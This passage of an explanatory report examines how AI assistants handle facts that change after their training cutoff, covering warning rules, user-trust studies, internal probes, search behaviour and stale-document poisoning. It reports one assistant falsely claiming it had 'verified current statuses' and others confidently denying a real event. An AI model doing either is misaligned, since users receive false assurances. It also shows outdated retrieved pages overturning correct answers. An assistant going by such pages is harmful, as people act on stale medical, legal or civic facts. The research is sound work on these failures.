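where p is the chance that the answer has changed, r is the chance that the warning leads the user to the correct answer, L is the loss from acting on the old one, and c is the cost of making someone read the warning. A 5 per cent chance of error can then be too small to mention in a pub quiz and far too large to leave out of medical advice. The assistant would keep the figure for p to itself, since OpenAI also tells it to avoid percentages unless somebody asks for them.

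A user might ask for the recommended dose of a drug. If dosing guidelines last five years on average, the chance of a revision within four months is only about 6 per cent. But a mistake could injure somebody, and the user can check a current label or ask a pharmacist in a few minutes, so L and r are both high and the answer should include the warning. Users seem to agree about the stakes. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues asked 1,000 American AI users how important it was to know when a chatbot was not confident. Of these, 79 per cent rated it important for health advice, 77 per cent for legal matters and 72 per cent for financial planning, compared with 59 per cent for everyday questions such as recipes.

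Tax thresholds can change when a new tax year begins. In Britain that happens on 6 April, in the gap between January and 31 May, so the trigger applies to a question about how much someone can earn before paying income tax. An assistant can give more than a general caution here, because the allowance was £12,570 in the 2025–26 tax year and the government had announced well before January 2026 that it would stay frozen for several more years. A reply that gives the figure, the tax year and the announced freeze gives the user nearly everything they need. Naming the tax year also dates the figure, so the statement stays accurate after that year ends.

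An answer naming the capital of Australia needs no warning. OpenAI accepts the plain statement that it is Canberra, and a hedge would not change anyone's plans. OpenAI even counts a mild hedge as a fault when the model is right about something widely published. If an assistant is asked for the MD5 hash of "hello" (a fixed string of characters that a standard program computes from the word) and puts "If I remember correctly" before the correct string, OpenAI marks the answer as having minor issues. Capital cities should not all be exempt from warnings, though. Indonesia's capital has a known change pending, because the country passed a law in 2022 to move it from Jakarta to a new city, Nusantara.

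An answer also needs no warning if it concerns a stated past date ("Who was mayor of Paris in 2019?"), or if it is arithmetic, fiction, or a summary of text the user supplied.

### A rule that a rater could check

OpenAI lets the assistant put a qualifier beside the doubtful part or at the end of the reply. The placement makes no difference in a one-line answer, but in a long one the warning belongs beside the claim, because the user may copy a mayor's name into a letter without reading to the end. One of eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed similarly suggested that the chatbot put the parts it was less sure of in bold and ask the reader to check them.

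Lists are an exception. Suppose the editor who wants a foreword for an anthology gets five names, all of people about Hoare's age. Each has about a 7 per cent chance of having died since January, which may seem too low to mention. But the chance that at least one of the five has died is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30 per cent. That risk is large enough to justify a sentence above the list advising the editor to check that each person is still living and available, which is much shorter than five separate warnings.

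A draft rule built from these parts could read:

An answer needs a warning when it relies on something being true today and either (a) that was due to change between the cutoff and the question date, or (b) the chance of an unscheduled change is above one in ten, or above one in a hundred where a mistake could endanger someone's health, money or legal position. For a list, these thresholds apply to the chance of a change anywhere in the list. The warning is one sentence beside the claim, with the date of the information and any expected change. If the user may act on the answer, the warning also includes where to check.

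The two thresholds are examples, and a developer would have to choose the actual values. A rater can check everything except part (b) with a dated copy of the question and a calendar. Part (b) needs an agreed table of how long different kinds of fact last. The rule would flag the answers about the mayor and the tax allowance under (a), and those about the price, the drug dose and the list of elderly scientists under (b), but it would not flag the answer about Canberra.

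### Events the model has never heard of

When a user asks about a claimed event after the cutoff, the assistant should say that it has no information from that period and look the event up if it can. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and the magazine *Wired* asked several assistants about it within hours. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), gives that version's cutoff as September 2024. Its training data could not have covered the raid whether or not it took place, so the absence of any record was not evidence against it. Perplexity, an AI search service, said that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", but it also denied the invasion and suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation, so the date did not work as a warning.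 Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, noted that Claude and Google's assistant had not made this mistake. When CJR repeated the question on 5 January, ChatGPT looked the event up and answered correctly.

### What warnings do to the people who read them

A warning can fail because readers ignore it or because it makes them doubt correct answers. There is some evidence of both, although the measured effects are mostly small.

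In June 2025 Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one exchange with a chatbot about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The chatbot's answer was right in some versions and wrong in others. Most versions carried a signal of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence advising the reader to double-check. People rated the answer's accuracy at 3.62 out of 5 on average when they saw a low-confidence signal and 3.77 when they saw a high-confidence one. Average ratings were also 3.62 for wrong answers and 3.77 for right ones, a difference of only 0.15 points in both cases. Warren and colleagues found no significant interaction between the signal and the answer's correctness, so there was no sign that low-confidence signals lowered belief in wrong answers more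 than in right ones.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been correct. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence signal and 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. The researchers infer that cautious signals may be preferable. That seems reasonable, but part of the difference is probably because the high-confidence signals had already raised trust, so it had further to fall.

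These were ratings of a screenshot, and people don't always act on their ratings. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measured reliance directly. When people estimated a number, a disclaimer about relying on the model and highlighting of its uncertain passages each made them less likely to switch fully or almost fully from their own estimate to the model's. On one of the reliance scores, however, the disclaimer group scored slightly higher than the control group (0.71 against 0.66) and the highlighting group scored lower (0.52), but neither difference was statistically significant.

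A warning can also make people doubt answers that don't deserve it. In *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (2020), people who saw a simple warning agreed less even with the reasonable claims. The researchers suspected that the system's many poor answers had made the warning more noticeable. If so, the same warning might have less effect with a modern assistant, whose answers usually look good.

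Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports that some readers took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more. The study was small and exploratory, with 52 participants and 378 ratings, and the placement of the disclaimer had no significant effect. Even people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.40 for the most influential version, which was in bold type at the end, so the question can't have measured much. Todkar's suggestion that readers stop noticing standard warnings is plausible, but these numbers only weakly support it.

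All of these warnings expressed doubt in general terms. A specific warning, such as "Paris was due to vote in March", gives the reader a reason to doubt only one fact, so it may do less to lower trust in the rest of the reply. None of these experiments tested a specific warning.

### How often to warn

The best argument for frequent warnings is that a stale answer looks exactly like a fresh one. Of the 1,000 people in the survey by Warren and colleagues, only 14 always verified what a chatbot told them, so most answers go unchecked unless something prompts the reader to check, which a warning can do. One of the interviewees wanted confidence signals to help decide "how much research I should put in myself". A warning takes a few seconds to read, and an old drug dose or a missed tax deadline can do far more harm than that delay.

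The argument against these warnings is that most would be needless. Of the 322 date-dependent questions that Zhang and Choi used, 48 per cent had answers that changed between 2018 and 2021. At a steady rate of change, the average answer would have lasted about 55 months, and only about 7 per cent would have changed within four months of a cutoff. The true figure is probably higher, because the most volatile facts change first. Even if it were double, six out of seven warnings would be attached to answers that were still right, and readers would learn to skip them. By sixteen months, about 25 per cent of answers would have changed, and a warning on every such question would be much easier to justify.

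A new assistant should seldom warn that its answers may be out of date, and should do so more often as it ages. In the early months, scheduled events should prompt most of the warnings. An election held since the training cutoff justifies a sentence of warning even if the incumbent won.

Developers have been under pressure to cut caveats. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) attributes the cuts in that model to user feedback, on problems that benchmarks don't always catch. Many of those caveats were no doubt worth cutting, but a developer that relies on complaints will hear about far more of the needless warnings than of the missing ones. A needless warning annoys people while they are reading the reply, when they can easily complain about it. Someone who addressed a letter to Mayor Hidalgo in May 2026 may never have learned that the name was wrong, or may have learned it weeks later and not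 thought of the assistant.

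## Can a model tell which of its facts have gone out of date?

To follow the draft rule, an assistant has to estimate which of its facts have probably changed. Without a search, it cannot tell that Tony Hoare has died, but it can recall his age, and that Paris was due to vote. Recognising that a fact is the kind that changes is a different ability from detecting that it has changed. Researchers have tested both, mostly on models smaller or older than those now in use.

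### A signal inside six small models

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested six open chat models with two to nine billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They asked each model 3,511 questions, covering 1,342 facts, about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. Software compared the name in each answer with the dated list of holders for that fact in Wikidata, a public database, as it stood on 27 April 2026.

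| Category | Had the fact changed since the cutoff? | Name in the answer | Llama 2's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | 279 |
| Anachronism | No | Somebody who had left before the cutoff | 130 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | 165 |
| Stale-recall | Yes | Somebody who had left before the cutoff | 190 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list | 864 |

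Llama 2's other 1,883 answers were mostly wrong answers about unchanged facts, which the researchers used only for training.

An obsolete-current answer was still correct at the model's cutoff but has since gone out of date. "Anne Hidalgo" would be one, like Llama 2's reply that Tom Wolf governs Pennsylvania in 2024. A stale-recall answer was already out of date when training ended. For example, when asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 gave Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the cutoff.

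Most of the wrong answers about changed facts had never been right. These confabulations made up 71 per cent of Llama 2's answers in the three "changed" categories, and between 52 and 86 per cent across the six models. Larger models presumably know more of the names, but with models this small it would be a mistake to assume that a wrong answer about a changed fact was once correct.

The researchers then looked for a sign of change inside the models. Each layer of a model passes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next layer. Elbadry and colleagues recorded the hidden state h at the start of each answer and trained a linear probe on it, which computes

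score = σ(w · h + b).

The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the weights so that changed facts scored high and unchanged facts scored low. The researchers tested the probe on facts it had not seen in training. They used only questions about years after the model's cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have done well just by detecting a late year in the question.

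AUROC is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on the six models, averaging 0.87. Measures of the model's confidence, such as the probability of its answer or how much its answers varied over ten attempts, averaged only 0.49 to 0.54. A separate probe scored 0.89 to 0.99 at distinguishing stale-recall answers from confabulations.

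The model's confidence was a poor guide to which answers were out of date. In 31 per cent of stale-recall answers, the model was more confident than in its median correct answer. This is a problem for any rule that applies only when the assistant is unsure, as the remedies in OpenAI's accuracy rule do.

### What the probe may be detecting

The probe learned from labels that the researchers made in 2026, and it may have learned which clues in the hidden state usually go with a change, such as signs that an office has high turnover. It can't be detecting news from after the cutoff, because the model has none.

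Elbadry and colleagues tested that explanation with the formula for ageing facts, 1 − exp(−ρt), where ρ is the number of times a year the fact changed before the cutoff and t is the number of years since the cutoff. The formula needs no access to the model, yet on the 92 per cent of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff, it reached an AUROC of 0.71, better than any of the confidence measures. The probe reached 0.91 on the same questions. It also reached 0.78 on the rest, where the formula could do no better than chance, so it must detect something besides turnover.

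In another experiment, the researchers gave pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. In every pair, the model with the earlier cutoff received the higher score in at least 97.5 per cent of cases. The researchers conclude that the score depends on what a particular model has learned. That seems right, but the later model in each pair could have been trained on text about the change, so the difference in scores does not show that the earlier model could detect that anything had changed.

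The probe also worked better on facts that often appear near dates in a large public collection of text (0.95 for the top quarter, 0.78 for the bottom). That would fit with the hidden state holding an estimate built from dated clues. If so, the probe should do well on the mayor of Paris and less well on the chair of an obscure company. It might not help with Hoare, because the study's relations didn't include whether a person is alive. A probe trained on the four original relations fell to 0.79 on fourteen new ones.

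### Do the model's own words show the same thing?

The closest Elbadry and colleagues came to asking models in words whether a fact had changed was P(True), a method in which a model judges whether its own answer is true. They compared ways of choosing which answers to check when a system can check only a fifth of them. Random choice would find 20 per cent of the outdated answers. P(True) found 32 per cent on average across four models, and the probe found 66 per cent. So the models' judgements of their own answers reflected only a little of what the probe could find. A model might do better if it knew today's date and had to say whether its answer had probably changed, rather than whether it was true.

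The researchers also suggest that models store information about rival holders without using it to answer. They took the average difference between the hidden states for stale-recall and stable-correct answers and removed it while the models were answering. None of Llama 2's 300 answers changed, and fewer than a tenth changed in each of three other models. But the difference they removed had almost nothing in common with what the probe reads, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models use the probe's signal.

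A developer can run a probe on the model's hidden state and add a warning when the score is high, even if the model's answer doesn't mention that the fact may be out of date. Outside raters usually can't do this because they see only the answer.

### Refusing questions about new events

A model might instead detect that a question concerns a period its training data doesn't cover. Pęzik and colleagues measured this with the news questions they had also used to locate cutoffs. A language model drafted about 8,400 candidate questions from a pool of about 80,000 news items, and people removed those with predictable answers, such as when Rosh Hashanah began in 2022. Every model received the same instruction to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

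To locate the cutoff, an algorithm called PELT divides the scores, in date order, into segments. It chooses the division that minimises

the sum of the segments' costs + penalty × the number of breaks.

A segment fits well when its scores lie close to their average. The algorithm adds a break only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty, so the researchers don't have to choose the number of breaks in advance.

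After the last break, the refusal rate ranged from 13 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 4B to 99 per cent for its Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Refusals before the first break | Refusals after the last break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.7% | 95.1% |

Pęzik and colleagues attribute the range mainly to differences in post-training, and also found that smaller models were more likely to guess. Gemma 3 27B, which has the same stated cutoff as the 4B version, refused 46 per cent of the time. Comparing two closely related models also suggests that training matters. Mistral Small 3.2 refused nearly every question about 2025 and attempted only 15, all incorrectly. A version that other developers had trained further answered more often, and earned at least partial credit on about 19 per cent of its 252 questions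 from after the cutoff.

A high refusal rate does not always show that a model recognises its cutoff, because some models refuse often before it too. Ministral 8B refused 92 per cent of questions after its break, but also 80 per cent over the whole period. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test of how well models recall world events, most models refused more often on events from 2023 to 2025, but Sabiá-3 had unusually high refusal rates even for events before its cutoff.

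The larger difficulty for stale answers is that these questions concern new events, about which the model has no information, whereas it has an old answer for a fact that has changed. A model that refuses 99 per cent of questions about recent news could still answer "Anne Hidalgo" without a warning when asked who is mayor of Paris, or say that the boxer George Foreman is alive when asked when he died. Pęzik and colleagues found a more serious case when they asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American standards. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff, and the reply gave no indication that the standards might have changed.

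### Does a model know its own cutoff?

A model that could correctly identify its own cutoff could at least attach the right date to its answers. Pęzik and colleagues list 23 models for which they had both the developer's cutoff date and the model's own answer. Six models gave the same month as the developer, and the other seventeen gave an earlier one. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which was the cutoff of GPT-3.5. A likely explanation is that it learned the date from text about or written by older models.

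Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared what models knew with what they claimed to know. They collected 2,226 dated American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. For inflation in June 2023, for example, the model first chose among 3.0, 3.4, 3.2 and 2.8 per cent. A separate question listed each figure twice, once with a statement that the model knew the value and once with a statement that it was guessing. The researchers measured knowledge only on questions that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would score about 27 per cent on those questions.

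GPT-5 answered 76 per cent of the remaining facts correctly but chose a "know" option for only 38 per cent of the full set. Among the facts it marked as unknown, it got 75 per cent right for the period its knowledge covered well and 33 per cent, not far above chance, for the time after it. If GPT-5 had to give a warning whenever it marked a fact as unknown, many of the warnings would accompany correct answers.

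Llama 3.3 70B erred in the opposite direction. Its accuracy on economic figures fell to chance after mid-2021, but its responses still indicated knowledge until early 2023. Meta gives the model's cutoff as December 2023, and Pęzik and colleagues found breaks in February and September of that year. Accuracy may have fallen as early as mid-2021 because economic figures are harder to memorise than headlines.

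*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and describes a model that denied having knowledge of any events from November 2023 onward.

### Does a model know what year it is?

Even an accurate cutoff date is of little use if a model answers as though no time has passed since then. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested which year models treat as the present. They asked for the year directly, and they also gave models unfinished sentences such as "In 1960 there" to see which verb they predicted. Predicting "was" treats the year as past, while predicting "is" or "will" treats it as present or future. The researchers took a model's current year to be the first year for which present and future forms were more probable than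 past ones.

For chat models, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the post-training data. A model with no date in its prompt therefore behaves as if the current date were close to when it was made. In the formula for ageing facts, t would then be close to zero, so almost no fact would seem to need a warning.

A date in the system prompt only partly corrects this. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a different year there, the models gave that year in 94.6 per cent of trials when asked what year it was, across 351 target years. The year implied by their verb tenses moved to the target year in only 1.7 per cent of trials. The researchers did not test whether verb tense affects warnings, and a model that states the date correctly can still use it in its reasoning. But a correct answer to "What year is it?" doesn't show that the model will consider the date when asked who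 the mayor is.

Developers have tried to train this ability directly. In 2023, Meta included about 1,000 examples tied to specific dates in the training of Llama 2's chat version. Each example included the date of the question, since the right answer to a question like "How long ago did Barack Obama become president?" depends on when the user asks.

### Can a model date what it remembers?

To give each claim its own as-of date, a model needs to know which period its information comes from. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models are bad at this. Its 721 multiple-choice questions are based on pairs of medical guidelines in which the newer version changed the older one's advice. Each question offers the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong alternatives and "I don't know".

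GPT-5 was right 79.7 per cent of the time when the question named the year of the newer guideline. Its accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent when the researchers changed the year to that of the older guideline, which made the superseded advice the right answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 78.1 to 27.4 per cent. The models compared were between 25 and 54 per cent as accurate on the older guidelines as on the current ones.

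This is partly encouraging, because patients usually want current advice. But it means a model can reproduce a recommendation without being able to date it. Advice that an assistant introduces with "According to the 2018 guideline" may come from 2024.

Guan and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with an old or a new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right time in 3.6 per cent of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.8 per cent, and three smaller models never did. The test is strict, since a few stray answers can spoil the pattern, but the scores are too low for strictness alone to explain them.

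The models' accuracy on current guidelines declined steadily as the guidelines became more recent, rather than falling suddenly at the cutoff, perhaps because fewer documents cite the newer ones. A model's knowledge of a guideline issued shortly before its cutoff may therefore be weak.

Telling a model to answer as of a given date does not reliably limit it to what people knew then. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave three models a plain instruction to ignore everything after an earlier date, and the models did so on 65 to 81 per cent of direct factual questions. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume a past date, its claims to already know the outcome fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but its accuracy hardly changed because it was still using the later information.

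### When accuracy seems to rise after the cutoff

One large study appears to show that a model's cutoff hardly matters to its accuracy. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, had five models label 61,514 claims in 30 languages as true or false, or give no verdict. GPT-3.5 correctly labelled 79.75 per cent of claims made after its cutoff and 66.05 per cent of earlier ones. GPT-4o scored 80.45 and 72.57 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B did about five points better on the later claims, and the 70B version stayed at around 55 per cent.

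Saju and colleagues offer several explanations. A claim made after the cutoff can be about an event that happened before it. OpenAI may have kept tuning its models on newer data. Models may also judge a claim by its style, such as how formal or detailed it is, which they can do without knowing about the event.

The study's design could also have contributed. The claims up to 2020 came mostly from an existing collection and the later ones from a different feed, so the two groups differ in more than date. GPT-4o also gave no verdict on 43 per cent of the claims, and its accuracy was calculated only on the rest.

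*Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) used a smaller but better balanced set of statements and found that accuracy fell markedly after the cutoff instead of rising. Half of its 600 statements came from before the September 2021 cutoff of the GPT models tested and half from after it. Each half had equal numbers of true and false statements, so a model that labelled every recent claim false would score only 50 per cent on the recent half. *TiEBe*, which asks questions about events instead of presenting claims to judge, also found a drop. The rise that Saju and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that models know about events after their cutoffs, and weaker still that they can recognise a stale fact.

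### What a rule can ask for

An assistant can reasonably be expected to recognise kinds of fact that change, because the information needed is simple. In the study by Elbadry and colleagues, a system that could check a fifth of its answers found 49 per cent of stale facts using only the past rate of change. But the researchers calculated those rates from Wikidata, so the result doesn't show that a model would work them out unprompted. A developer could help by training the assistant on the table of lifetimes that the draft rule needs. Even the probe found only 63 per cent of stale facts in the same test, so a rule that expected a warning on every changed fact would require better detection than anyone has measured.

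The developer should supply the current date and the cutoff, because models are unreliable about both unless told. A rule can then require the model to warn about scheduled changes, such as the one in Paris. Requiring an as-of date for each fact is riskier, because the model may invent one. A general statement such as "My information runs to about January 2026, and may be older on this subject" is less precise but easier to justify.

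No rule can require an assistant to know from memory that an unscheduled change, such as Hoare's death, has happened. A rule can require the assistant to warn that he may have died, given his age, but the assistant would have to give the same warning if he were still alive.

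## When should the assistant search, and does searching settle the matter?

An assistant that can search the web can learn of Tony Hoare's death, which it could never work out from memory. To do so, it has to recognise that the fact needs checking, search for it, find a page recent enough to record the change, and use what it found. A mistake at any of these steps can leave the user with an outdated answer, with a link that makes it look checked.

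### Recognising the need to search

Whether a model searches depends partly on how the user words the question. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs, and 200 about well-known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90 per cent of the news questions and 1 per cent of the others. They searched 98 and 99 per cent of the time when a news question contained a time word such as "2025" or "latest", and 82 and 77 per cent of the time when it didn't. Mistral Small's rates were 34 and 2 per cent, and it often chose "not enough information" when it could have searched.

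The study is preliminary, and its record of whether each model searched is useless for one model and doubtful for another. But a question can be time-sensitive without containing a time word, as "Who is the mayor of Paris?" is.

Unlike those questions, many requests depend on a new fact without asking about it. When Phukan and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, it recommended the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. When they asked whether the museum would be open, the same model found the closure and suggested alternatives. BLINDTOCHANGE measures this difference.

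### Direct questions and indirect requests

Suppose an event changes a fact from f_old to f_new, and so changes what is known about the world from K_old to K_new. Let A(q; K) be the set of valid answers to a question q, given the knowledge K. The event matters to exactly those questions for which

A(q; K_old) ≠ A(q; K_new).

A direct question asks outright which of f_old and f_new holds, such as "Is Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist, alive?" Every other question whose valid answers change is indirect. The benchmark uses one kind of indirect question, a request for recommendations. If C(q; K) is the set of people eligible for the request, the event must remove some person x from it:

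x ∈ C(q; K_old) and x ∉ C(q; K_new).

The request that tests Hoare, who has died, is for someone to write a new foreword. The one that tests Anne Hidalgo, who has left office, is about which leaders of European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. An answer passes if it doesn't recommend the person for something they can no longer do, even if it doesn't mention the death or departure.

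A model could also pass by luck if it would never have suggested Hoare anyway. Phukan and colleagues therefore gave each model each request three times with search turned off, and kept the request for that model only if it recommended the outdated person every time. Each model's score without search is therefore zero on its remaining requests. Of 10,390 candidate requests about deaths, 935 remained for Claude Opus 4.7 and 3,092 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores describe requests for which the outdated person is an obvious choice, and a model would fail less often on an ordinary mix.

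The filter does not remove luck entirely. A search on veteran computer scientists might turn up five other suitable people, and the model could then leave Hoare out without learning that he had died. If anything, the indirect scores overstate how often models discovered the change.

The events were 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, all taken from Wikidata. The researchers tested eight models, usually on 200 requests of each kind. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and five from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.7-Max and MiMo-V2.5-Pro). The researchers tested each model in its provider's own search product, if there was one, and tested all eight in a shared set-up with the same search tool and system prompt. In that prompt, they gave the current date and the model's cutoff, and told the model to search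 before answering if a fact might have changed since the cutoff. Most models ran at both low and high reasoning effort, which sets how much working they do before answering. A language model marked the answers, and a researcher who marked samples of 200 agreed with it at least 98.5 per cent of the time.

### How often the models noticed

At high effort, the models answered direct questions about deaths correctly at least 96.5 per cent of the time in every combination of model and set-up except MiMo-V2.5-Pro in its own set-up, which scored 86 per cent. On indirect requests in the providers' own set-ups, accuracy was lower by a median of 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 at low effort. For offices, the median drops were smaller, at 15.0 and 18.7 points, so models seem more likely to check whether someone still holds a job than whether they are still alive.

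| Model and set-up | Effort | Deaths, direct | Deaths, indirect | Offices, direct | Offices, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, own | Low | 96.0% | 58.5% | 97.7% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, own | High | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, shared | Low | 96.5% | 26.5% | 96.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, shared | High | 97.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4, own | Low | 99.0% | 57.5% | 86.0% | 76.5% |
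| GPT-5.4, own | High | 100.0% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4, shared | Low | 99.5% | 35.5% | 96.5% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4, shared | High | 100.0% | 94.5% | 99.5% | 94.0% |

In the shared set-up, Opus 4.7 did not search on 68 per cent of the requests about deaths at low effort and 23 per cent at high effort. No other model went above 8 per cent at high effort. When Opus 4.7 made at least two searches, it was right 79 and 78 per cent of the time at the two effort levels. The median for the other models was 82 per cent, so it used search about as well as they did. GPT-5.4 also often skipped searching at low effort, on 58.5 per cent of a set of requests that five models shared. At high effort it searched on 97.5 per cent of requests about deaths, with a median of 16 queries each, and did better than any other model.

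Phukan and colleagues also sorted the failures in the shared set-up by cause. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort, at least 75 per cent of the failures on deaths involved no query that could have revealed the change. For offices, a median of 50 per cent involved no query directly about the change. More effort helped almost entirely by prompting the missing search. It cut the failures without a relevant query by 28.9 points on average, and accuracy on deaths rose by 28.1 points.

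Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 now have successors, which may search more. The result still matters for anyone writing a rule, because the models' system prompt already included an instruction to search when a fact might have changed. That instruction only works if the model identifies that its answer depends on such a fact, and a request for a foreword contains no reminder of this.

### Searching for the wrong thing

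A model can search several times without checking the fact that changed. Qwen3.7-Max was asked to suggest veteran British artists known for iPad landscapes who might accept a commission. It made four searches, including one for David Hockney's iPad pictures of the Yorkshire Wolds. The results described the pictures, and the model recommended Hockney, who had died on 11 June 2026. All four queries were relevant to the request, but none was likely to turn up an obituary.

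DeepSeek-V4-Pro did check whether Ed Iskenderian, a pioneer of hot-rod engines, was alive, but it searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025" and found reports of his 103rd and 104th birthdays. He had died on 4 February 2026. The answer gave his age as 105, which he would have reached in July 2026, and assured the user that it had "verified current statuses". The model must have used the current date to work out his age, even though it searched for the previous year. That fits the finding of van Adrichem and colleagues that a date in the prompt changes what a model states about the year more than how it behaves.

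Training can make models put dates in their queries. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) reports that legal search agents favoured the period of their training cutoff, even when a question was about another date. The researchers trained an agent called LegalSearch-R1 on questions tied to particular dates and rewarded it for the final answer, without instructing it on how to write queries. Over 112 training steps, the number of its queries with an explicit time reference rose from about 100 to more than 250. On one test it wrote 502 such queries, while agents built on the same model with the same system prompt wrote 97 to 227, and its consistency with the dates in the questions improved by 58 to 80 per cent.

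A date in the query only helps if it is the right one, as the Iskenderian search shows. For a question about the present, the query should include the current year or no date. It should also leave out the remembered answer where possible, because a search for "Anne Hidalgo mayor of Paris" will mostly find pages from her twelve years in office, while "mayor of Paris" has a better chance of finding her successor. To check whether a particular person is alive, the assistant has to search for the name, but adding "died" or "obituary" will match a report of the death better than adding "alive".

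### Finding an old page

Old pages, including official ones, stay online after the facts on them change. Opus 4.7 once ran a sensible search for current Indian chief ministers who had also been railway minister. It found an undated page on the West Bengal government's site that presented Mamata Banerjee as chief minister, so the model recommended her. She had left the post on 9 May 2026.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how easily such a page can spoil a correct answer. They collected 317 reversals, cases in which official advice or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They first asked each question without any document. They then gave the model one outdated document and counted how many of its correct answers became wrong:

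poisoning rate = correct answers that became wrong ÷ answers correct without the document.

The rate was 30 per cent for a Llama model and 37 per cent for a Qwen model when the prompt did not tell them to trust the document. It rose to 66 and 75 per cent when the prompt told them to follow the document wherever it conflicted with their own knowledge. Across four open models and four subjects, the rate under that instruction ranged from 17 per cent in software to 91 per cent in medicine. A single outdated document also overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5, a better model, had got right on its own.

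The model received only the old document, which is a harsher test than most real searches. When the document was up to date, the open models followed it 97 to 100 per cent of the time. They seem to follow whatever they receive, so whether their answers are up to date depends largely on which page the search returns.

A publication date did little to make the models more selective. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The old advice still applied on one date but had lapsed by the other. Models changed their answers only modestly. When the prompt also included the date the advice stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models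 improved less.

The large models could therefore compare two dates, but they rarely inferred from a document's age that it might be out of date. Few web pages state when their information will expire, so an assistant often has to work that out from what it knows about elections, tax years or the length of a term. For example, a page from February 2026 that names Hidalgo as mayor of Paris is good evidence until the March election and poor evidence afterwards.

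Sorting the results by date before the model sees them helps a little. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with one current and two outdated documents, and it cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top.

Wrong or misleading dates are common. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examined Google and DuckDuckGo searches limited to pages from before a chosen day. About a third of the pages contained later information (33.2 and 34.5 per cent), presumably because people had edited them since. These were new facts under old dates rather than old facts under new dates, but they show that a search engine's date for a page doesn't reliably tell you how old the information on it is.

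### Finding the new fact and ignoring it

For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, restricted to PayPal's own site and with Chriss's name in the query. It received 18 results, opened none, and answered yes, citing an outdated article, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

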